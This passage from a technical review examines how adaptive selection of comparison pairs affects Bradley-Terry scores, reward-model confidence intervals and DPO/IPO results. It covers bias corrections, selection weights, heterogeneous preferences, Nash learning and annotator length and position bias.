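where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that item $i$ beat item $j$. The selection rule looks only at earlier results, so the second product does not depend on the true scores and has no effect on the fit. The same results always give the same scores, but misleading sets of results come up more often under adaptive pairing.

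Estimating from adaptively chosen comparisons is like estimating a probability when the number of trials depends on the results. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until the first head and estimates the chance of heads as one divided by the number of tosses. The average estimate is 0.69, although the true chance is 0.50. If the number of tosses is fixed in advance, the share of heads averages 0.50.

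The selection rule also has no effect on a Bayesian posterior, because it has no effect on the likelihood. A developer who used the right prior and calculated the posterior exactly would therefore state the right level of confidence on average, however the pairs were chosen. In the example, a prior under which essays rarely differ much would have kept the four scores close together. But ensembles of reward models only approximate a posterior, and the uncertainty estimates from Gleave and Irving's ensemble predicted its errors poorly.

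### Shrinking the scores

A penalty on extreme scores is the simplest correction. Hamilton and Tawn refitted the essay data with several penalties and measured the standard deviation of the scores:

| Method | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's correction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy opponent | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
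| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

(Eight essays won or lost all their random comparisons, so the fit without a penalty has no finite answer there.)

Firth's correction, a standard way to reduce bias, relies on an information matrix that is correct only when the schedule contains no information about the scores. The ε-adjustment, which Hamilton and Tawn believe is the most widely used in this field, moves an essay's score towards the middle according to the share of comparisons it has won. Under adaptive pairing most essays win about half, so the adjustment has little effect. The dummy-opponent method gives each essay a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average essay.

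The α-adjustment adds a small fraction of a win for each essay over every other, including pairs that nobody compared. This fills in the missing comparisons between the two groups in the four-essay example. The adjustment worked best on the adaptive data, but α = 0.5 seems to shrink the scores from random pairs too much, so the right strength depends on how adaptive the schedule was. The benchmark is also imperfect because it uses the combined data, which include the adaptive judgements.

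Hamilton and Tawn recommend a bootstrap correction instead, which measures the bias by simulation:

1. Fit the scores to the real labels.
2. Treat those scores as true and simulate the whole assessment, keeping the random first round but letting the pairing rule choose later opponents from the simulated results.
3. Refit the scores, repeat 40 times and average them.
4. Subtract the average change from each original score.

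If an essay's original score is 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.8, the method has added about 0.8, so the corrected score is 2.2. In tests with 100 simulated items and 20 Swiss rounds, this correction removed nearly all the bias, regardless of the starting penalty. The simulated scores also give confidence intervals, but the paper shows only an example and does not report how often the intervals contain the true score.

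The bootstrap requires knowing the exact rule for selecting pairs. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the real essays because the details of the pairing algorithm were unavailable. A developer training a language model knows the rule, and simulated labels are free, but each repetition would have to select pairs and refit the reward model again. In online training, the labels also change the policy and therefore the responses, so a faithful simulation would have to repeat the whole training run. The method looks practical mainly for a linear reward model on frozen features and a fixed set of responses.

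### The defenders' reply

The software's developers accepted that the inflation was real. According to Kimbell, they had found a warning sign of their own when two teams judged the same International Baccalaureate essays. The SSR was 0.95, but the two sets of results correlated at only 0.64. The teams may have valued different qualities, which would also lower the correlation. Two earlier studies of mathematics work had found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 with an SSR of about 0.9, so the SSR was not always so misleading.

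The developers then ran simulations and found that inflation was worst in the early rounds and when judges could barely tell the pieces apart. They raised the minimum gap between paired pieces from 0.67 to between 1.5 and 2.5, and advised users not to trust the SSR until after 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Kimbell reports that Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds would deal with the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble.

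His doubt seems justified. When every item has its own score, a comparison is most informative if either item is equally likely to win. A gap of 0.67 between the two scores gives 90% of that maximum, a gap of 1.5 gives 60% and a gap of 2.5 gives 28%. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs average 50%. A gap of 1.5 is then only about a fifth more informative than random pairing, and a gap of 2.5 is much less informative than random pairing. These figures use true gaps. Early on, fitted gaps are exaggerated, so the true gaps between the chosen pairs would be smaller. Adaptive pairing helps more when quality varies widely. With a standard deviation of 6.6, random pairs average only 17%.

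Optimal design already suggested that pairing responses by closeness alone saves little for a narrowed policy. Judges also have trouble telling such responses apart, and in the simulations inflation was worst when responses were hard to tell apart.

RM Education, which now owns the software, says in *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a page on its RM Compare product site, that the inflation has been "understood and addressed". The page also tells users that ten comparisons per item can be enough, citing the analysis by Kinnear and colleagues. But Kinnear and colleagues based that advice only on non-adaptive sessions, and they meant collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items. Since each comparison involves two items, every item then appears in about twenty comparisons, twice as many as the page suggests.

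Individual results can also be considerably uncertain even when the SSR is high. In *Beyond reliability*, Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026) used the revised software to regrade 107 law exam papers. The SSR was 0.85 in one course and 0.89 in the other. More than 90% of the new grades were within one grade of the originals, but fewer than half matched exactly. Some of the mismatch must come from the original grades, which usually depended on a single examiner, and from where the teachers drew the new grade boundaries.

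### The price of a valid confidence interval

For a linear reward model, the usual 95% interval for a predicted gap is

$$\hat g\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$$

where $z$ is the difference in features and $V$ is the total information from the labels. The derivation treats the list of pairs as fixed. The error in the fitted weights is then a sum of independent noise terms with fixed coefficients, and with enough labels it is close to normally distributed. Under adaptive selection, the coefficients depend on earlier noise, so the error can be biased and far from normal.

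The usual intervals work well when pairs are chosen without using earlier results. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) simulated random pairs and found that 95% intervals generally contained the true score at least 95% of the time. Coverage was accurate after at most 25 comparisons per item. The SSR took longer to stabilize, and the paper recommends at least 41 comparisons per item before relying on it. The simulations did not test adaptive pairing.

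There are intervals that remain valid under any selection rule, but they are much wider. For ordinary linear regression with noise of standard deviation 1, a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, replaces the 1.96 with

$$\sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\delta}+\log\frac{\det V}{\det \lambda I}}$$

plus a small term that depends on the size of the weights. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, and $\lambda I$ is the prior term in $V$. The second logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of features $d$, so the interval becomes wider by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms. With 100 features, 10,000 labels, $\lambda=1$ and feature differences no longer than 1, the multiplier can reach 21.6. That makes the interval 11 times as wide as usual, and it would take about 120 times as many labels to make up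 for it.

Lattimore (2023) proves in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* that, in a continuous-time version of the problem, this penalty for adaptive selection is unavoidable in general. The result describes the worst case over all selection rules, so the penalty may be much smaller for a particular rule.

Zhao and Jun's staged algorithm separates choosing pairs from estimating rewards by using fresh labels for the final fit. This roughly doubles the number of labels, a far smaller increase than a factor of 120.

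Selecting pairs in batches offers some of the same protection, because the labels in a batch can't affect which pairs are in it. A developer can calculate a valid interval from the last batch alone, but that leaves out the labels from earlier batches. With larger batches, flukes have fewer opportunities to affect the selection, but the selection also responds more slowly to real information. Shen and colleagues got better results with smaller batches, but those results concern the reward model's accuracy, not its confidence estimates.

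### What inflated scores would do to a policy

Verhavert and colleagues note that adaptive pairing may do little harm if one needs only a ranking, but that exaggerated scores are a problem if one uses the values themselves. Reward models are used both ways. A developer who picks the best of eight responses needs only their order, but policy training divides the reward gap by $\beta$, so if every fitted gap were three times too large, training would behave as if $\beta$ were a third of its chosen value. For example, at $\beta=0.1$, a true gap of 0.5 should multiply the ratio of two responses' probabilities by about 150, but a fitted gap of 1.5 would multiply it by over three million. The policy's outputs would then converge faster, leaving fewer informative pairs for the next round.

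The threefold figure comes from essays with separate scores and no penalty, and a reward model is probably less vulnerable. Its weights are estimated from thousands of labels on different prompts, and most responses appear in only one comparison, so a lucky response isn't then compared with a series of stronger ones. But an early fluke can still distort the weight on a feature. If the first few labels happen to favour long explanations, the ensemble's heads may come to agree that longer is better. A rule that selects pairs on which the heads disagree will then stop selecting pairs that test length, and the mistake will last. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in language-model training.

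To break this feedback, Verhavert and colleagues propose scoring a reference set of essays using non-adaptive pairs, then fixing those scores and comparing each new essay only with members of the set. The pairing can still be adaptive, because a new essay's lucky win no longer changes other essays' scores. They report that this reduced the number of comparisons without increasing the spread. For a language model, the reference set would have to contain scored responses to the same prompt, or annotators would have to compare responses to different prompts. The method is therefore better suited to a small set of recurring test prompts than to training on new ones.

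### Selection weights

Selected pairs also distort estimates of the reward model's accuracy. Suppose 80% of ordinary pairs are easy and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other 20% are hard and it gets 60% right. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs is 84%. If half the pairs selected for labelling are hard, its accuracy on the selected pairs is 75%.

The remedy is to weight each label by how much more or less likely selection made it. In this example, hard pairs get a weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and easy pairs $0.8/0.5=1.6$, which brings the estimate back to 84%. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, work out the weights for a developer who draws items one at a time from a pool of $N$ without replacement. If the $m$-th item had probability $q_m$ of being chosen and the developer labels $n$ items in all, its weight is

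$$1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

When every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, the weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, an item that was four times as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of about a quarter.

The weights work only if every remaining pair has some chance of being chosen. Asghari and colleagues always label the pair with the highest variance, so every other pair has zero probability of being chosen, and no weighting can correct for their omission. A developer could instead draw pairs at random in proportion to their variance, but a pair with a very low probability would get a very large weight if drawn, making the estimate erratic.

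If the preference model is right, training on enough selected labels leads to the right rewards without the weights, and weighting mostly adds noise. Farquhar and colleagues found that removing the bias could help simple models, but that the bias could be useful when training neural networks on few labels because it partly offsets overfitting. They did not test reward models, and nobody seems to have tried the weights on them since.

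### A separate random test set

Test labels on randomly chosen pairs, like the tenth set aside in the last section's rule, avoid most of these complications. An ordinary confidence interval for accuracy is valid no matter how the developer chose the training pairs, as long as the test responses come from the current policy and their labels never influence training or selection.

The same labels can reveal exaggerated scores. Suppose the true gap is 1 but the reward model predicts 3. That corresponds to annotators preferring the better response 95% of the time, when they actually do so 73% of the time. With 100 such pairs, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the discrepancy would be obvious. The developer could then multiply all the predicted gaps by the single factor that makes them best fit the random labels. This can correct a uniform exaggeration without knowing the selection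 rule, but it can't fix a wrong ranking. Checking the result requires new test labels.

Researchers already commonly test reward models on held-out human labels, as in the experiments of Melo and colleagues and of Zhao and Jun. Both used labels from existing datasets, but a developer running online training needs labels on the current policy's responses, because old test pairs become less relevant as the policy improves.

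Late in training, many random pairs will be near-copies or near-ties, on which even a perfect reward model would be right only slightly more than half the time. Low accuracy on a test of random pairs may therefore be due to the pairs rather than the reward model. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first good one also tends to make the final figure too high. A developer can avoid this by having people label one last set of random pairs after deciding to stop.

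## What if the preference model or the labels are wrong?

Most of the methods described so far assume that each response has one true score and that labels differ from it only because of random noise. If so, enough labels on almost any set of pairs lead to the same rewards, and a poor choice of pairs only wastes money. Otherwise, the choice of pairs also affects which rewards the developer gets, no matter how many labels they buy.

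### When one score per response is not enough

Chen and colleagues, whose analysis of collapse came up earlier, prove that DPO's solution with unlimited labels is the same for every way of sampling responses if and only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, $Q_{ij}$ the probability that the fitted scores imply, and $\mu_j$ the share of response $j$ among the samples. At the solution, every response $i$ satisfies

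$$\sum_j \mu_j\,(P_{ij}-Q_{ij})=0$$

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, some set of scores makes every bracket zero, and the shares don't matter. Otherwise, the errors can only cancel on average, and the shares determine which errors cancel.

This formula assumes that the sampler draws the two responses independently. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, for pairs chosen in any other way, a Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average mismatch (KL divergence) between true and fitted probabilities, weighted by how often the data compare each pair. An error on a pair that nobody compares therefore has no weight in this average.

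Take the three responses from the discussion of dueling bandits. Response 1 beats both others 51% of the time, and response 2 beats response 3 90% of the time. No set of scores fits this. If 1 is slightly better than 2, and 2 is much better than 3, then 1 should beat 3 about 90% of the time as well. IPO, the relative of DPO that Chen and colleagues mainly study, ranks responses by their average win rate against the samples when the reference policy is uniform. Response 1 therefore comes first only if

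$$0.01\,(\mu_1+\mu_2)>0.39\,\mu_3$$

which means that response 3 must make up less than 2.5% of the samples. DPO has the same threshold, because Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that it also ranks responses by average win rate.

Choosing pairs directly can have an even larger effect. These are the Bradley-Terry fits with unlimited labels on different sets of pairs:

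| Pairs labelled | Score of 1 minus score of 2 | Predicted share preferring 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 1–3 | 0.04 | 49% |
| All three equally | −0.53 | 63% |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | −2.16 | 90% |

The true share is 49%. Neither ranking is plainly wrong, since response 1 wins every contest and response 2 has the higher average win rate under equal sampling. But the developer never chose between these two standards, so the selection rule determined which one was used.

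In online training the shares also change on their own. Suppose all three responses start equally likely, the reference policy stays uniform, $\kappa=10$ and the current policy generates every sample. Response 3's share falls from a third to 5.1% after one round of IPO and 2.2% after two. Response 2 ranks first in the first two rounds, response 1 is narrowly ahead in the third, and response 2 leads again in the fourth.

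Chen and colleagues prove that IPO ranks responses correctly under any sampling distribution if preferences never weaken as responses get further apart in quality, which is a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry. The example breaks this condition because people prefer 1 to 3 less strongly than they prefer 2 to 3. Without the condition, every fixed sampling distribution produces a wrong ranking for some sets of preferences. If one response beats all the others, sampling it nearly all the time does put it first, because every other response then mostly faces an opponent it loses to, but the developer would have to know the winner already. Some consistent orders can't be fully recovered with any sampling distribution.

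### Where the failures come from

The most likely reason for Bradley-Terry to fail is that annotators want different things. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, in which every individual follows Bradley-Terry:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

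Response 2 has the highest average reward, but DPO ranks it first only when response 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the samples. Group B's very strong liking for response 2 hardly shows in the labels, because a preference rate can't exceed 100%. The paper also fits rewards to 5,101 people's answers to a Pew survey question about buying electric cars. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed which answer ranked first. The researchers selected that question, though they report similar discrepancies in other surveys.

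Narrowing may reduce this problem. When every group's reward gap is small, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so averaging over groups gives almost the same result as a single score. For two equally sized groups with gaps of 0.5 and −0.3, 52.4% of annotators prefer the first response, and Bradley-Terry with the average gap of 0.1 predicts 52.5%. But a near-tie can also occur when two groups disagree strongly. With gaps of 3 and −2.8, the average gap is again 0.1, but only 50.5% prefer the first response.

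A good fit does not prove that the scores measure quality, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry holds automatically if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. The fitted score is then the logarithm of how much more likely the preferred source is than the rejected one to produce a given response. DeltaQwen, which always prefers the large Qwen model's response to the small one's, creates this kind of data. A perfect reward model for it would identify which model wrote a response, which may be one reason the reward model actually trained on it was so poor.

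### Modelling the preference instead of the score

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the single score for each response with a preference model that takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best estimate for each pair is the true share of people who prefer the first response, whether the pair makes up 1% of the data or 50%. In the three-response example, such a model learns 51%, 51% and 90% under any sampling that includes all three pairs.

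With no score to maximise, Munos and colleagues instead aim for the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They also add a KL penalty. In the example, the equilibrium policy always gives response 1. Munos and colleagues also expect a practical benefit in online training, because a developer could keep adding comparisons to one preference model instead of relearning the reward whenever the policy changes.

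Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove a guarantee for the Nash method in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. They evaluate a method by the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility it achieves. With unlimited comparisons, this ratio is at most about $b/2$ for the Nash method, where $b$ measures how sharply users' choices respond to utility, so the bound is about 2.5 when $b=5$. The bound holds however the developer samples the pairs, and no method can guarantee a better one if each user makes only one comparison. For RLHF and DPO, the ratio can be arbitrarily large if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, and a rule that selects for different responses makes the draws dependent. These are worst cases, so a typical developer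 might lose much less.

Munos and colleagues acknowledge that when data are finite, a preference model's accuracy depends on how many comparisons of a given kind the data contain. Adaptive selection collects many comparisons of some kinds and few of others. A preference model also has more to learn than a Bradley-Terry model. For 16 responses, it must learn 120 pairwise probabilities rather than 15 relative scores, because it cannot deduce that response 1 beats response 3 from the fact that 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3. When Bradley-Terry is nearly right, a developer with few labels is probably better off using it.

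The Nash solution can also depend on a very close comparison. If response 1 beat response 2 only 49% of the time, the equilibrium in the example would switch entirely to response 2, and telling which response wins at that margin takes about 15,000 labels, as calculated earlier. The wrong choice would lose a direct comparison only slightly more than half the time, but the developer could not confidently say which policy the preferences support.

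The experiments don't settle the matter. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had PaLM 2, a large language model, compare the summaries. PaLM 2 preferred the best Nash version to the RLHF version 59.8% of the time, while a version trained only against itself was about level with RLHF, at 48.9%. The researchers warn that the comparison is not fair, because the two approaches relied on different learned models. It also does not show whether the Nash versions would have changed less under a different choice of pairs.

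### Bias on close pairs

Random noise averages out as labels accumulate, but bias does not. Suppose that annotators like length for its own sake, which adds 0.3 to the score of the longer response. If the better response is the shorter one, they choose it with probability $\sigma(g-0.3)$, where $g$ is the true gap:

| True gap | No bias | Better response is shorter | Better response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
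| 0.1 | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 69% |
| 1 | 73% | 67% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 85% | 91% |

At a gap of 2, the bias changes few labels. Below a gap of 0.3, it reverses the majority, and more labels only make the wrong answer look more certain. With 1,000 labels on the pair in the top row, the majority would pick the worse response more than 99.9% of the time. Policy training then magnifies the error. If two responses are equally good, a bias of 0.3 at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the ratio of the longer one's probability to the shorter one's by 20, compared with the reference policy.

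Labelling near-ties makes the reward model more biased only if the annotators' bias grows as the gap between the responses shrinks, for example because annotators who can't decide pick the longer response, or the first one. If the bias is always 0.3, a linear reward model with a feature for length learns a weight that is too high by the same amount from any set of pairs. But if annotators pick the longer response when they can't decide, a rule that favours near-ties would make the reward model overweight length even more, and it would do so on every other pair too.

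There is some evidence of this in people, though it comes from comparing images. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers asked to pick the images most similar to a reference image tended to choose the ones placed nearest to it. The tendency was strongest in the phase where many of the images were very similar, and the researchers suspect it appears when no choice looks better than another. It had a small effect on their results.

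The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that language-model judges show the most position bias when the two responses are close in quality. But a constant bias would also reverse more choices on close pairs, so this doesn't show that the bias grows. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares language-model judges with people in several languages. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favored the longer one more than people did, by 9.1 percentage points. This gap was absent when the lengths differed by less than 25%.

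Measurements of length bias in human labels on text are harder to interpret. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal writing, annotators preferred the better text more often than chance, and length was associated with about 66% of that margin. But the better texts were mostly longer, and a good legal answer may need the space to deal with exceptions. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looked for length-biased labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, many of which are close in quality. Among the 100 most suspect labels, the preferred response often contained factual errors and the rejected one was more accurate. Neither paper breaks down its result by how close the pairs were, and a developer would need that breakdown to know whether near-ties make the bias worse.

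Showing responses in random order stops position bias from favouring either one. It does not remove the damage, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show for language-model judges. Let $D$ be the share of equal pairs on which the judge picks the first response minus the share on which it picks the second. For close pairs, a fit that ignores position shrinks the reward gap to about

$$(1-D^2)\times\text{true gap}$$

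even if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has $D=0.8$, so the fitted gap is only 36% of the true one. The prediction closely matched the shrinkage in 15 real judges.

The developer can recover much of the loss by recording the order of the responses and including it in the fit. With the judge above, measuring the gap of a close pair takes about 7.7 times as many labels as with an unbiased judge if the fit ignores position, and 2.8 times as many if the fit includes it. Milder bias causes little loss. An annotator who picks the first of two equal responses 60% of the time has $D=0.2$, which shrinks the gap by only 4%. Randomizing the order is therefore probably enough for human annotators, unless they are careless.

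Length is harder to deal with because the developer cannot randomise it. OSCAR includes a term for length in its fit and sets it to zero when predicting which response is better. Setting it to zero would also remove any real value that length has, the same problem as in the legal texts. For near-ties, a developer could choose pairs of similar length, as long as other pairs show how much people value thoroughness.

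### Data chosen for one model

Labels are often reused after the model that selected the examples has been replaced, so it matters whether they suit the new model. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019) trained new models on text examples that a different model had selected for labelling. The new models did not consistently beat models trained on randomly chosen examples.

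Direct tests on preference data are scarce. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with two copies of Gemma, described earlier, the set of comparisons that was best for one copy was worst for the other. The experiment covered only one pair of models, but the two were much more alike than a model and its successor usually are.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) provide a possible explanation in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so no setting of them matches the true rewards exactly. Even if the labels follow Bradley-Terry perfectly, DPO then finds the closest match, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

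Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter. Raising the parameter makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. Nearly all the labels compare responses 1 and 3, and they correctly show that 1 is better. The policy can widen the gap between 1 and 3 only by raising its parameter, which also suppresses the best response. Now give the same labels to a second policy, whose parameter raises response 2 and lowers response 3. With $\beta=1$ and both policies starting from equal probabilities, the results are:

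| Raising the parameter | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|
| Favours 1 over 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Favours 2 over 3 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

Such a complete reversal is much less likely in a model with billions of parameters, and nobody seems to have measured how much of this effect carries over when a real model is changed. The effect is still a reason to keep the labels and train a separate reward model on them. Gopalan and colleagues note that if the rewards are accurate, RLHF with a reward model cannot push the average reward below its starting point.

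Pairs chosen for a wide gap in true quality should transfer between policies better than pairs chosen for a small implicit margin, because the quality gap does not depend on the policy. The implicit margin reflects what one policy has yet to learn, so pairs with a small margin may be of little use to a policy that has learned different things. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both used pairs of strong and weak responses, which suggests that such pairs can suit more than one model, although neither team compared them with random pairs.

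### The price of a random share

A developer can insure against some of these failures by labelling a share of pairs at random, and there is a simple limit on what this costs. Let $M_{\text{sel}}$ be the information per label from the selected pairs and $M_{\text{rand}}$ the information per label from random ones. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels goes to random pairs, the information per label is

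$$(1-\epsilon)\,M_{\text{sel}}+\epsilon\,M_{\text{rand}}\;\succeq\;(1-\epsilon)\,M_{\text{sel}}$$

The sign $\succeq$ means that the left side is at least as informative about every combination of weights. This is true because a label never carries negative information. The variance of a predicted gap depends on the inverse of the information, so for any feature difference $z$ and a budget of $N$ labels,

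$$\text{variance with the random share}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}\cdot\frac{z^\top M_{\text{sel}}^{-1}z}{N}$$

The last fraction is the variance under full selection. If 20% of the labels are random, the variance is at most 25% higher, and collecting at most 25% more labels restores the original precision. The limit is 11% if 10% of the labels are random and 100% if 50% are.

The limit applies when the random labels are worthless, which could nearly happen late in training if most random pairs are near-copies. Usually the random share needs fewer extra labels. In the earlier example with one weight, the best pairs had a feature difference of 2.4. If random pairs have a difference of 1, a 20% random share needs only 12% more labels. If the selection rule is worse than random, as in several of the earlier experiments, the random share reduces the number of labels needed.

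The derivation needs several assumptions:

- The preference model is correct, the features stay fixed, and there are enough independent labels for the inverse information to approximate the variance.
- Every label costs the same, and the fit uses all of them.
- The design is fixed. The selected part contains the same mix of pairs as it would under full selection and does not react to the labels.

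Adaptive selection violates the last assumption. With fewer labels to learn from, the rule may choose worse pairs, or the random labels may correct it and improve its choices. The usual variance formula is also unreliable under adaptive selection, for the same reason that reliability figures for essays were inflated. The 25% is therefore useful for planning but isn't guaranteed. Labels held out for testing must be counted separately because they add nothing to the fit. If a developer holds out 10% of the budget and uses another 20% for random training pairs, 70% is left for selected pairs, and the limit rises to 43%.

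Choosing some pairs at random protects best against confident mistakes, such as the ensemble's false agreement about length in the last section, because random pairs can still include comparisons that the selection rule no longer picks. If 20% of pairs are random, a round of 64 labels contains about 13 of them. A later model would also have some comparisons whose selection did not depend on the earlier model's weaknesses.

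If the preference model is wrong, random pairs help only partly unless the developer also reweights the labels. In the three-response example, labelling only pairs 1–3 and 2–3 placed response 1 below response 2 by 2.16. Replacing a fifth of those labels with labels on random pairs reduces the difference to 1.52. Adding selection weights like those in the last section reduces it to 0.53, the same as if every pair had been random. The random share makes this reweighting possible because it gives every pair some chance of selection and caps the weights at $1/\epsilon$, or 5 for a 20% share. But weighting adds variance, so the 25% limit no longer holds.

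Random pairs are as subject to annotators' bias as any others. They also can't include a good answer that the narrowed policy has stopped giving, unless some responses come from another source.
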